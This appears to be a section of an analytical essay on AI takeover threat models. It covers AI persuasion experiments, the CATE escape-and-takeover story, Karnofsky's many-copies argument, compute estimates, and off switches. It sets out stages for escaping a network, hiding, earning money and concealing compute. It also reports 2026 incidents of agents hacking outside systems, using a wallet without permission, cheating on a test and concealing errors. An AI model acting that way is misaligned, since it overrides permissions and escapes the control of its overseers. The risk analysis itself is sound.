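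*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers (who raise money by talking to strangers) and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had picked the topics and prepared for about eight hours, and the top prize was £1,000. Some of them returned for another experiment after two four-hour sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place.

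| Human persuaders | Points they moved people, compared with a neutral chat | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last figure in the right-hand column comes from a slightly different calculation.) AI also converted more opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

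The AI normally wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. A slower, narrower channel therefore reduces an AI's persuasive power, but it has the drawback described above. The slowed AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and people felt they had learned less from it.

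Changing someone's opinion is different from getting them to act. In the final experiment of the 2026 series, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that a conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The AI's effects on opinions and on actions were uncorrelated, so a study of opinions may be a poor guide to whether people would do what an AI asks.

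Most of the change in opinion wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that AI could raise as well as lower people's belief in conspiracy theories, but also that a later correction reversed the rise. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), AI persuaded better than people who were paid to succeed, but participants complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that it was unreliable. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a warning beforehand also gives some protection.

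### How far this is from taking over a mind

These results fall far short of the claim that Yudkowsky set out to test. The participants had volunteered to talk about politics, and little depended on their answers. More than half of the opponents still did not support the AI's position afterward. The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers worked on the large trials, says the real-world effects remain uncertain because people may not choose to have long, fact-filled conversations with an AI outside a study.

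But the trials do not refute the claim either. The claim concerns an AI far more capable than the ones tested, and none of these trials recruited people who had decided in advance to refuse. A closer test would give a current model several hours with gatekeepers who would lose a large sum of their own money if they gave in. The trials do rule out the assumption that an AI is no more persuasive than a person.

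An AI might not need to take over anyone's mind to be released. Suppose it has only a 1% chance of persuading any one gatekeeper. If any of a hundred people can release it alone, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gives in is about 63%. If five people must all agree, the chance falls to one in ten billion. The second figure is far too low if the same argument would work on all five, or if persuading one helps persuade the rest.

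That persuasion fades is also less reassuring here than in an election. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision, but the charity still had the original money. Similarly, a gatekeeper who is persuaded for only ten minutes can release an AI permanently, unless the release is delayed and someone can cancel it in the meantime.

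## An AI online without a body, and without power to manipulate people

Many AI agents have no gatekeeper to persuade, because their owners connect them to the internet from the start. They still have no bodies, and many people find that reassuring. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay written to answer this view, says it usually holds that a strong AI can hardly affect the real world unless somebody puts it into a robot, and that it would not turn against the people who maintain its servers and power supply, because it needs them.

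### What Grace asked for

In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, written for MIRI in 2014, Katja Grace asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer could come to control substantial physical resources or manufacture things on a large scale if it couldn't use molecular machines, as Yudkowsky had suggested. She preferred answers that needed only technology "normal scientists would expect in the next 15 years", and so as little advanced nanotechnology (engineering with molecules) as possible. She hoped that a list of routes would help people prepare, and that concrete stories would motivate them more than abstract arguments.

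Readers suggested that the AI could run an honest business and buy what it needed, or break into one computer after another. They also suggested that it could do freelance work and pay people to do physical tasks for it, give such good advice that those who followed it got ahead of everyone else, or threaten people.

Some readers thought these routes fell far short of a takeover. One defined taking over the world as capturing a quarter of its economic output, which was then about $85 trillion a year. By this reader's estimate, an AI that won the entire market in high-speed share trading would make a billion or two a year, or roughly 0.002% of world output. That definition is demanding, since an AI could cause a catastrophe without capturing $21 trillion a year. Still, an AI could become very rich by ordinary standards and remain a small part of the world economy.

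Another reader suggested a rule to keep magic out of the stories. The AI could have any skill that some person has had, and could do many jobs at once, but each job had to be one a person could do. The reader applied this rule to earning money, renting computers and recruiting helpers, and concluded that each action seemed feasible but the plan as a whole still sounded like magic.

### An AI called CATE

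One reply, posted in June 2014, follows an AI called CATE (Complete Artificial Takeover Entity), which aims to become so powerful that people can't threaten its survival. The reply's author wanted to make the AI's task as hard as possible, and argued that people plan for a godlike AI because it is the worst case, then start to treat it as the normal case.

CATE has internet access, but the author imposes these restrictions:

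- It equals the best human at every intellectual task and surpasses them at none.
- It cannot write a message that makes every reader obey.
- It predicts people better than most people do, but it has no foresight beyond that.
- It knows no science beyond obvious extensions of current theories, and needs time, computing power and experiments to develop anything new.
- It can think only on something like a server farm, so it can't hide on a laptop.

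Because CATE can't predict who would win a conflict, it also has to avoid notice until it is overwhelmingly strong.

The story has six stages. CATE breaks out of its researchers' network, hides its escape and looks for computers to run on. It then earns money, first by doing odd jobs online and later by finding flaws in software. The author also considers fraud, but expects it to attract unwanted attention. With a few million dollars, CATE founds a web-hosting company whose staff work remotely and never meet their chief executive. The company opens small server farms all over the world. In the last stage, CATE takes over, either by offering people things they want or by doing damage.

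CATE never builds itself a body. The author thinks that a body would only give opponents something to attack, and that anyone with enough money can get people to make almost anything. CATE's biggest problem is finding enough computing power. Cloud companies give away too little free computing power to run it, renting more requires an income, and a large network of hijacked machines could attract security researchers. The more computing power an AI needs, the harder it is to escape unnoticed.

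That obstacle has shrunk since 2014. Another of Grace's readers guessed then that an AI would need about ten petaflops (ten million billion calculations a second), which only a handful of supercomputers could reach at the time. A single server built for AI can now exceed that speed, at least in the less precise arithmetic that AI models use, and cloud companies rent out such servers.

CATE still depends on physical work. It has no robot to do this work, so it pays technicians to install its servers and builders to construct the buildings that house them. Lacking a body is therefore a weak restriction on an AI that can earn and spend money, but a much stronger one on an AI that can't.

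### Where the story goes beyond its own rules

CATE is supposed to escape because it is cleverer than the best human hackers, but the author has just said that it is only their equal. This inconsistency is easy to fix, since an ordinary hacker can get out of a badly defended network. But then the escape depends on how well the researchers defended their network, which the story doesn't specify.

The last stage is harder to fix. Once CATE has money, servers and contractors, the author declares that it has won, reasoning that if such an AI couldn't easily take over the world, AI would not be an existential threat. A sceptic can accept that conditional, deny that CATE could easily take over, and conclude that AI is not an existential threat. The author also gives CATE unprecedented intelligence and technology, which the restrictions were supposed to limit.

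Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has explained why he thinks this stage would fail. He was responding to Karnofsky's argument that a large enough number of human-level AIs could defeat humanity. Lee imagines an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asks how it would build an army:

- Large factories need permits in most developed countries, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for.
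- Skilled workers would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government.
- On a deserted island the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries.
- Small secret workshops could make light weapons, but not the heavy equipment that a global war requires.

This is a good argument against conquest by an AI that starts with nothing and builds its own army, but it doesn't apply to an AI that governments have already put in charge of weapons. Lee accepts that such an AI could be dangerous, and his remedy is to keep weapons out of AI's control. His argument also doesn't rule out most of the fifth stage, because a web-hosting company is an ordinary business and its builders have nothing to report. CATE's story makes it plausible that an AI without a body could become rich and hard to find, but it doesn't show that such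 an AI could take over.

### Taking away deception and pressure

CATE can't persuade everyone, but it can lie, and does so in several stages. A tighter restriction would stop the AI from telling people anything false, threatening them or exploiting their weaknesses. It could still do paid work and trade honestly. It could also break into computers through software flaws, which doesn't require fooling a person, but it could not trick an employee into revealing a password.

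| Stage | What CATE does | What is left without deception or pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | Breaks out of the network | The same, if flaws in the software are enough |
| Hiding | Misleads the researchers | Hoping that nobody looks |
| Computing power | Rents or hijacks computers | Renting from companies that accept an AI as a customer, or hijacking until somebody notices |
| Money | Works online under false names | Working for people who will pay an AI |
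| Organisation | Runs a company with an invented chief executive | Working through a real person who agrees to run the company |
| Takeover | Makes offers or does damage | Honest offers, or damage without threats |

What the AI can do depends largely on whether it may keep quiet about running without its owners' permission. If it has to announce this, few companies will rent it a computer, and somebody will probably call the owners. If it only has to answer truthfully when asked, it can keep working for customers who never ask. Either way, the main obstacle is now finding somebody willing to sign contracts and open bank accounts for it, rather than getting computing power.

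An honest AI could still become powerful by being useful. One of Grace's readers imagined that the founders of Google had found, by chance, an AI that invented their search engine and business model. Another asked whether an AI at the head of such a company would control it. A chief executive can negotiate a merger, but can't get a group of scientists to start producing nerve gas. People would give this AI authority to do a particular job, and many would stop obeying if it tried to do something else.

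### Hiring people openly

CATE hides from its staff who they work for, but an AI may not need to. In early 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes some of the first jobs. One agent offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", and another tried to hire someone to collect a parcel from a post office. People who sign up know that their employer may be an AI, so the site roughly tests whether an AI can hire people without deceiving them.

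Soon after its launch, RentAHuman claimed more than 81,000 registered people and about 80 active agents, or roughly a thousand people for each agent, according to The News International's article *Rent-a-Human lets AI agents hire people for real world tasks*. The site has since advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

The number of profiles doesn't show how much work gets done. According to Qazinform's *AI now hires humans for physical world tasks*, several people applied for some early jobs, but nobody completed them. People also seemed to be setting up many of the tasks themselves, so it was unclear how much hiring the agents did on their own. The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick.

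Although collecting a parcel is also a long way from helping with a takeover, most of the jobs in CATE's story are about as innocent. An electrician who wires a server room doesn't learn what the servers will do, and would probably do the same work for an AI that paid on time. An honest AI would have trouble when a job looked suspicious enough for the worker to ask what it was for.

AIs have brought people together without paying them, too. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, mentions language models that planned a storytelling event and invited people to it, and a model that caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. That model wasn't trying to gather a crowd, so the parade is evidence that people act on false information from an AI, not that the AI could plan anything.

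### Agents that broke into outside systems

An AI that can't deceive or pressure anyone can still break into computers, as real agents did in 2026. During an internal test in June, an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was trying to answer a question about public spending on medicines. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that the agent saw unpublished totals and the names of internal files, and that the portal held no private information about individuals. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. The government's systems had missed it, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that investigators would look into why.

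OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face, an AI company. During a test of their hacking skills, they used a file-sharing service to exchange ideas about how to cheat. These included ways to reach the internet, which was off limits, and then to attack Hugging Face's systems (Fortune, 2026). *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know until Hugging Face told it weeks later. Models from Anthropic, another AI developer, hacked into three organisations during testing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

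In October OpenAI disclosed four more cases from June and rated two of them critical, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). That brought the published total to 19. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) gives the details:

- One model found access to somebody's cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to buy something it needed for its task. Its written reasoning raised the question of permission, but it went ahead on the assumption that the owner had abandoned the money.
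- Another model was supposed to look for public information. It got into an organisation's internal system, made changes there and kept its access even after the changes had been reversed. It also downloaded 147,451 rows of unpublished data without telling its evaluators.

These agents did several things that CATE does. They broke into outside systems, and one spent money that wasn't its own. They also went unnoticed for weeks or months, in some cases without any known attempt to mislead the people responsible. So an AI that can't lie may have more time than the table suggests, simply because people aren't looking.

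But the agents were trying to finish the tasks OpenAI had given them, and nothing in these reports suggests that they aimed to take over. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, records that no agents had left OpenAI's network, so OpenAI could still switch them off. The agents could do their tasks without moving elsewhere, so these incidents don't show how hard it would be for an AI to move.

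Current systems don't meet the restriction on deception either. Martin describes a model that, during its development, wrote hidden notes reminding itself to conceal errors from users.

### Dictators and jailed crime bosses

*Memetic Judo #2* gives a quick answer, which it credits to Karl von Wendt, to people who doubt that an AI could change the world much without a body. By their reasoning, a human dictator couldn't change it much either, because he can't invade a country alone. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar comparison with crime bosses who ran their organizations from prison.

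These comparisons show that a person can do enormous harm without using much physical strength, but they begin with someone who already has power. A dictator takes over an army, a police force and a tax office, and each soldier obeys partly because the others do. A jailed crime boss usually built the gang in person, and still has members outside who can punish anyone who disobeys. An AI that has just escaped has neither an organisation nor a reputation. Lee, again in Understanding AI, points out that it would start with no friends and couldn't meet anybody face to face, though people tend to be most easily persuaded by those they know and trust.

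A better comparison would be someone who gained followers without meeting them. One of Grace's readers suggested Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonym of Bitcoin's unknown inventor. Another pointed out that most members of the religious movement Falun Gong have never seen its leader. So people will follow someone they know only from a distance, though neither example involved ordering followers to seize power.

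People can also become attached to an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that when OpenAI switched off a version of ChatGPT, partly to replace it with one that flattered people less, many users demanded it back. They add that the chatbot wasn't trying to win supporters. But complaining to a company is easy, and most of those users might not have broken the law for the chatbot. Their loyalty may also have come from the flattery, which the restriction on exploiting people's weaknesses would rule out.

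Taking away the AI's ability to deceive and pressure people weakens the comparison with dictators much further. A dictator who could neither lie to people nor frighten them would have to rely on paid staff and supporters who agreed with him. Some leaders have achieved a lot with only that kind of help, but their followers can leave.

### The people who keep the machines running

Lee's main objection is that AI needs people to maintain the physical world. In his original essay, he wrote that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, replace failing servers or do many similar jobs. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, and its servers would fail one by one.

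Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, discusses this problem with Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*. She calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. That would take mines, chip factories, power stations and enough robots to run them. She thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never does.

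Part of their disagreement is about robots. Manufacturers already produce humanoid robots in the thousands or tens of thousands, but Cotra accepts that these are not very useful yet. She suspects that software holds them back more than their bodies do, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too, because human hands are hard to match and a robot that needs repairs every week is too expensive to use. He also expects progress to be slow, since six years before the conversation he had written that small delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere, and they still hadn't.

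Training data is among the things robot software lacks. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) explains that robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so companies buy videos of people doing housework. More videos should improve the software, but robots' elbows will still wear out.

Lee's other reason is that much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories. An AI could question the workers beforehand, but Lee expects a company to warn its staff if a stranger kept asking them oddly specific questions. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it's profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out much of the rest by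 trial and error.

Even if Lee is right about all of this, an AI's dependence on people protects them much better against extinction than against takeover. Rulers have always depended on farmers, and that hasn't stopped them from ruling. The engineers who maintain a power line don't decide which computers use the electricity. To cut off a hidden AI, people would have to find the machines it runs on or shut down a great many data centres, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. They might shut down that many in an emergency, but they would first have to agree that the situation was an emergency.

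A patient AI could also wait until robots were good enough. The argument from dependence holds only if the AI wants to survive and understands what it needs. An AI that cared only about a short-term aim, or that misjudged how long its servers would last, could cause a catastrophe that also destroyed it.

One of Lee's readers objected that AI could direct people through systems they already trust. An AI running a warehouse could choose what the staff packed and where they shipped it, and an AI running a map service could send drivers anywhere. Lee thought these were good examples but had trouble seeing how traffic jams and swarms of toy drones would lead to a takeover. He agreed that AI could disrupt politics in unpredictable ways, but he considered this very different from claiming that it could cause human extinction.

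If an AI's dependence on people is a safeguard, governments could try to preserve it. Another reader proposed a ban on robots with enough dexterity to replace human repair workers. Somebody else preferred to allow these robots as long as an on-site operator controlled them, so that nobody could direct them over the internet. The reader who proposed the ban replied that inspectors could check a robot's dexterity more easily than they could find a hidden wireless connection. Both rules would give up some of the benefits of automation, and the ban would be very expensive.

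The safeguard could also weaken long before AI becomes fully self-sufficient. Cotra asks Lee to imagine unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do whatever an AI tells them. Lee thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but that it would take tens of millions of people around the world, since somebody has to be at each mine and each broken cable. Cotra thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands, and an AI might then need only a small group of coerced or willing people. An AI that couldn't pressure anyone would need volunteers or paid staff. Cotra would like researchers to estimate how many people AI depends on now and track how the number changes. She guesses that it is also tens of millions today.

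## AIs no more intelligent than people

CATE equalled the best human at every intellectual task, but there was only one of it, and it struggled to find enough computers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky keeps the limit on intelligence and lifts the limit on numbers. Earlier arguments relied on an AI with something like Bostrom's six superpowers, and Karnofsky wants to show that the danger doesn't depend on them. His argument has four premises:

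1. An AI can do roughly any intellectual task that a person working remotely at a computer can do.
2. Training this AI takes far more computing than running it afterwards.
3. The computers that trained it can therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each.
4. The copies coordinate with one another to overthrow humanity.

Karnofsky thinks that if all of this holds, humanity has a "civilization-level problem". He compares the AI copies to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

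### Where the several hundred million comes from

Karnofsky uses Windows to illustrate how much more an AI model costs to train than to run. Windows cost Microsoft a great deal to develop but costs each user very little to run. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), running one copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, far less computing power than training it.

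The number of copies comes from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates how much computing an AI would need by comparing it with the brain. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years of work, which he rounds to 300 million.

That figure is a total amount of work, so the number of copies running at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies for a year. If it took 100 days, the computers must have been faster, and they could run about 1.2 billion copies for 100 days. To run the copies, the company must also own the computers or be able to afford to rent them again.

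Karnofsky's running cost is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report. He chose figures that suit an AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036, and says that the central ones would give even more copies. But if training takes 10³⁰ calculations and only the running cost is higher, the population shrinks quickly:

| Calculations per second for one copy | Copies that could run for a year | Share of the world's 5 billion working-age people |
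|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ (Karnofsky's figure) | 317 million | 6% |
| 10¹⁵ (ten times higher) | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10¹⁶ (a hundred times higher) | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a reason to expect higher running costs. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which makes each copy more expensive to run. The first human-level AI might then cost more and think more slowly than the people it replaces.

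Even 3.2 million copies would outnumber the United States armed forces, including reserves. Higher running costs are a bigger problem for the next step in the argument, in which the copies earn money, rent more computers and multiply into the billions. A copy that earns $300 a day and costs $30 a day to run can pay for itself and nine more. At $300 a day it can pay only for itself, and at $3,000 it needs a subsidy.

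So far, AI has been cheap to use for the tasks it can do. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that a software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do for $1 to $10.

### How many minds the world's computers could run

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Grace (2016) got a far smaller number. She imagined someone taking over all the world's computers and using them to run AI as efficient as the human brain. She estimated that the world's hardware could perform at least 2 × 10²⁰ calculations per second. Published estimates for the brain ranged from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵, with a median of 10¹⁸.

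The world's computers could run about a hundred or a thousand extra minds under the median estimate of the brain's computing power. Grace compared this to the staff of a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages. The lowest estimate gives fewer than 100 million minds, while under the highest, all the computers on Earth could not run one.

Karnofsky's number is larger partly because he imagines much more hardware. If his AI trained for a year, its computers would do about 3 × 10²² calculations per second, about 160 times Grace's minimum estimate of the whole world's computing power in 2016. He also assumes that running a mind takes only a ten-thousandth of the computing power in Grace's median estimate. Her median would reduce his 317 million copies to about 32,000, which is smaller than the workforce of many companies.

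The hardware he imagined now exists, although no single company owns it. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI chips at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each H100 is rated at about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Together, the chips could do about 3 × 10²² per second. That could run 300 million copies using Karnofsky's figure for the computing each copy needs, or 30,000 using Grace's median, and fewer in practice because chips rarely reach full speed. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about how much computing one mind needs.

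Researchers can measure how much computing existing models use instead of guessing about brains. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 was producing 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of 80 million people. But in tests on software tasks, GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do eight hours of a person's work, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

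Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) allows a similar calculation for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Running a model about as capable as GPT-5, these chips could produce 6 billion tokens per second on typical coding work, or 500 million when each request includes a very long text. At GPT-5's rate of tokens per workday, that equals 5 million to 650 million digital workers. The capacity grows about 3.4-fold each year. The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million digital workers for the whole world, about what Epoch estimated for OpenAI alone.

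Based on these estimates, several hundred million seems a reasonable number to consider, though it is near the optimistic end. But the estimates cover only work that AI can already do, and Karnofsky's argument requires AIs that can do nearly everything a remote worker can.

### Abilities that don't rise together

Current AI doesn't have a single level of ability to compare with a person's. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, calls this "jagged intelligence". The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* describes AI systems that solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer told leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they advised him to walk.

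AI abilities are also uneven in paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

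In the report covered by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to hand over. Still, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal survey preferred working with the newest model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Some complained, however, that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking.

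The length of task that AI can handle also depends on how reliable it has to be. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated from the companies' data that, for AI to succeed 80% of the time, a task can be about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

Today's AIs are much better at some skills than others, so "no more intelligent than people" could mean two very different restrictions. If an AI's best skill can't exceed a person's, an AI this uneven would be hopeless at many jobs. If its worst skill has to match a person's, it would probably be far better than people at mathematics and programming. Karnofsky's argument only works if the AI has no serious weakness, because an AI that is brilliant at trading but can't keep a secret would be bad at conspiring.

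Running many copies of an AI can make up for some weaknesses. If one copy has a 25% chance of finishing a piece of code, and ten copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 94%. This works only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded and the copies don't all fail for the same reason. It works badly for tasks that require secrecy, since one clumsy attempt to deceive a bank could alert the bank to the other nine.

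### Whether the group is still human-level

Karnofsky's restriction applies to each copy separately, and a group of copies would have several advantages over a group of people. Copies don't sleep, so *Counting AGIs*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests counting one that runs all day as three people who each work eight hours. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means roughly human-level AI.) When one copy learns something, its developers may be able to give the knowledge to all the others, whereas every human engineer needs years of training.

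Copies may also work faster than people. *Counting AGIs* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expects millions of copies to work at 10 to 100 times human speed. It adds that an AI working ten times as fast is more like ten workers, which makes it hard to say what counts as one AI. However, 01.me reports that agents write code and documents much faster than people but are no faster at operating ordinary desktop software, where they need 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

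A company can design an airliner even though none of its employees could do it alone. Three hundred million skilled workers who never slept and could share what they learned would outperform any company, and at many tasks they would amount to a superintelligence, even if each copy were no more intelligent than a person. Karnofsky's argument is a reply to people who doubt that a single AI will ever be a supreme genius, but it doesn't show that AI would be dangerous without any superhuman ability.

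A large group of AIs has limits too. Copies of the same model are likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand copies of a mediocre chess player may all overlook the same move. More workers also can't speed up some processes, such as the growth of a crop. And humanity is also a large group, with eight billion members who already control the factories, armies and power stations.

The restriction might not last long either, because AIs that can do a researcher's job can help build better AIs. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably mostly because AI was doing some of the research. Naam cites economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. *Counting AGIs* lists several things that could hold AI near the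 human level for a while, including a technical plateau, a government-imposed pause and a war that disrupts chip supplies.

### Whether the copies would work together

Karnofsky starts from the assumption that people, "for some weird reason", keep building AIs that cooperate against humanity. He says little about how the AIs would coordinate, except that they could open e-mail accounts and write to each other. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face found their own way to communicate, but they were all taking the same test, so they had a reason to help one another.

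Identical copies of an AI may not have the same interests. If each copy's goal is to keep itself running, the copies become rivals when servers are scarce. If they all want the world to contain as many solar panels as possible, it doesn't matter to any of them which copies survive, so they have good reason to cooperate. Companies also give copies different instructions and different work, which could give them different goals.

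A large conspiracy would normally be hard to keep secret. Suppose each of 300 million copies of an AI has a one-in-a-million chance of telling someone about the plan. If they decide independently, about 300 of them will tell. If they are so alike that they all decide the same way, the chance that anyone finds out falls to one in a million. This similarity could also help the people trying to catch them. Developers can test one copy thousands of times and, if it can't distinguish a test from real use, learn something about all the others.

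AIs from different developers would be less alike, and some people expect them to keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs prefer one another's aims to ours, because the contest would then be between all the AIs and all the people. His reply assumes that the AIs would coordinate. If they want different things, some may side with people, at least while it suits them.

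No developer's AIs would start with most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* thinks this would change quickly, because a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid everyone else for computers. The essay's authors replied that other customers would already have some of those computers under long-term contracts.

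### Warning signs and off switches

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts that they would be enough. He points out that people in revolutions can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together. The AIs he imagines mostly behave well while they wait for such a chance. A few get caught causing trouble, but people keep using AI.

That last part resembles what happened in 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, describes how the company responded when it discovered in July that agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that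 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Yet the median OpenAI researcher used 62% more AI in October than in September. AIs that were deliberately waiting to act would also give people less to notice than these agents did.

The July shutdown shows that a company can switch off AIs that run on its own machines, once it knows there is a problem. Leaving the machines idle is harder. In August OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing devoted to models of that class fell by a further 59% within a week. Other models took up about 85% of the computing Astra had lost.

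Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder. He says the AIs would therefore need an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run computers and build equipment without interference. They could get human allies to buy land and rent servers, or use a company's servers while making them appear to do their normal work. Once a headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

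He also suggests that a huge population of AIs could fit into a fairly small space, perhaps underground. That is doubtful with present hardware, since by his own figures 300 million copies would need about 15 million H100s. At roughly 700 watts each, the chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. One per cent of them would need about 100 megawatts and could run 3 million copies. A site of that size could pass for an ordinary company's data centre, and more efficient chips would make it easier to hide. The rest of the population would still be on servers that people could switch off, if they were willing to lose the work those servers did.

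### When people make only a few copies

Karnofsky thinks a cautious world that limited the number of copies would have problems of its own. He borrows the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If human-level AI existed but people ran very little of it, most of the world's computers would be available to any AI that escaped. It could gather servers, helpers and money much as CATE did, but use them to run more and more copies of itself. From outside, this might look like a small group of people running a trading business.

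How fast an escaped AI no more intelligent than people could multiply depends on how much spare computing there is. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while supply grew 3.4-fold, so an escaped AI would have to outbid paying customers for computers. It would also have to compete for work with legitimate copies that were just as good and didn't need to hide. It could multiply most easily if human-level AI had been invented but was barely in use.

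## An AI without new technology

Karnofsky's copies would win with computers, money and helpers that already exist. The best-known takeover story, which Yudkowsky told in his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), depends on molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things by placing individual atoms or molecules. Nobody has made such machines, and some people find the idea so far-fetched that they dismiss the danger of AI along with it. Grace discouraged nanotechnology in the replies to her 2014 request. Taking nanotechnology away altogether shows how much of the danger depends on it.

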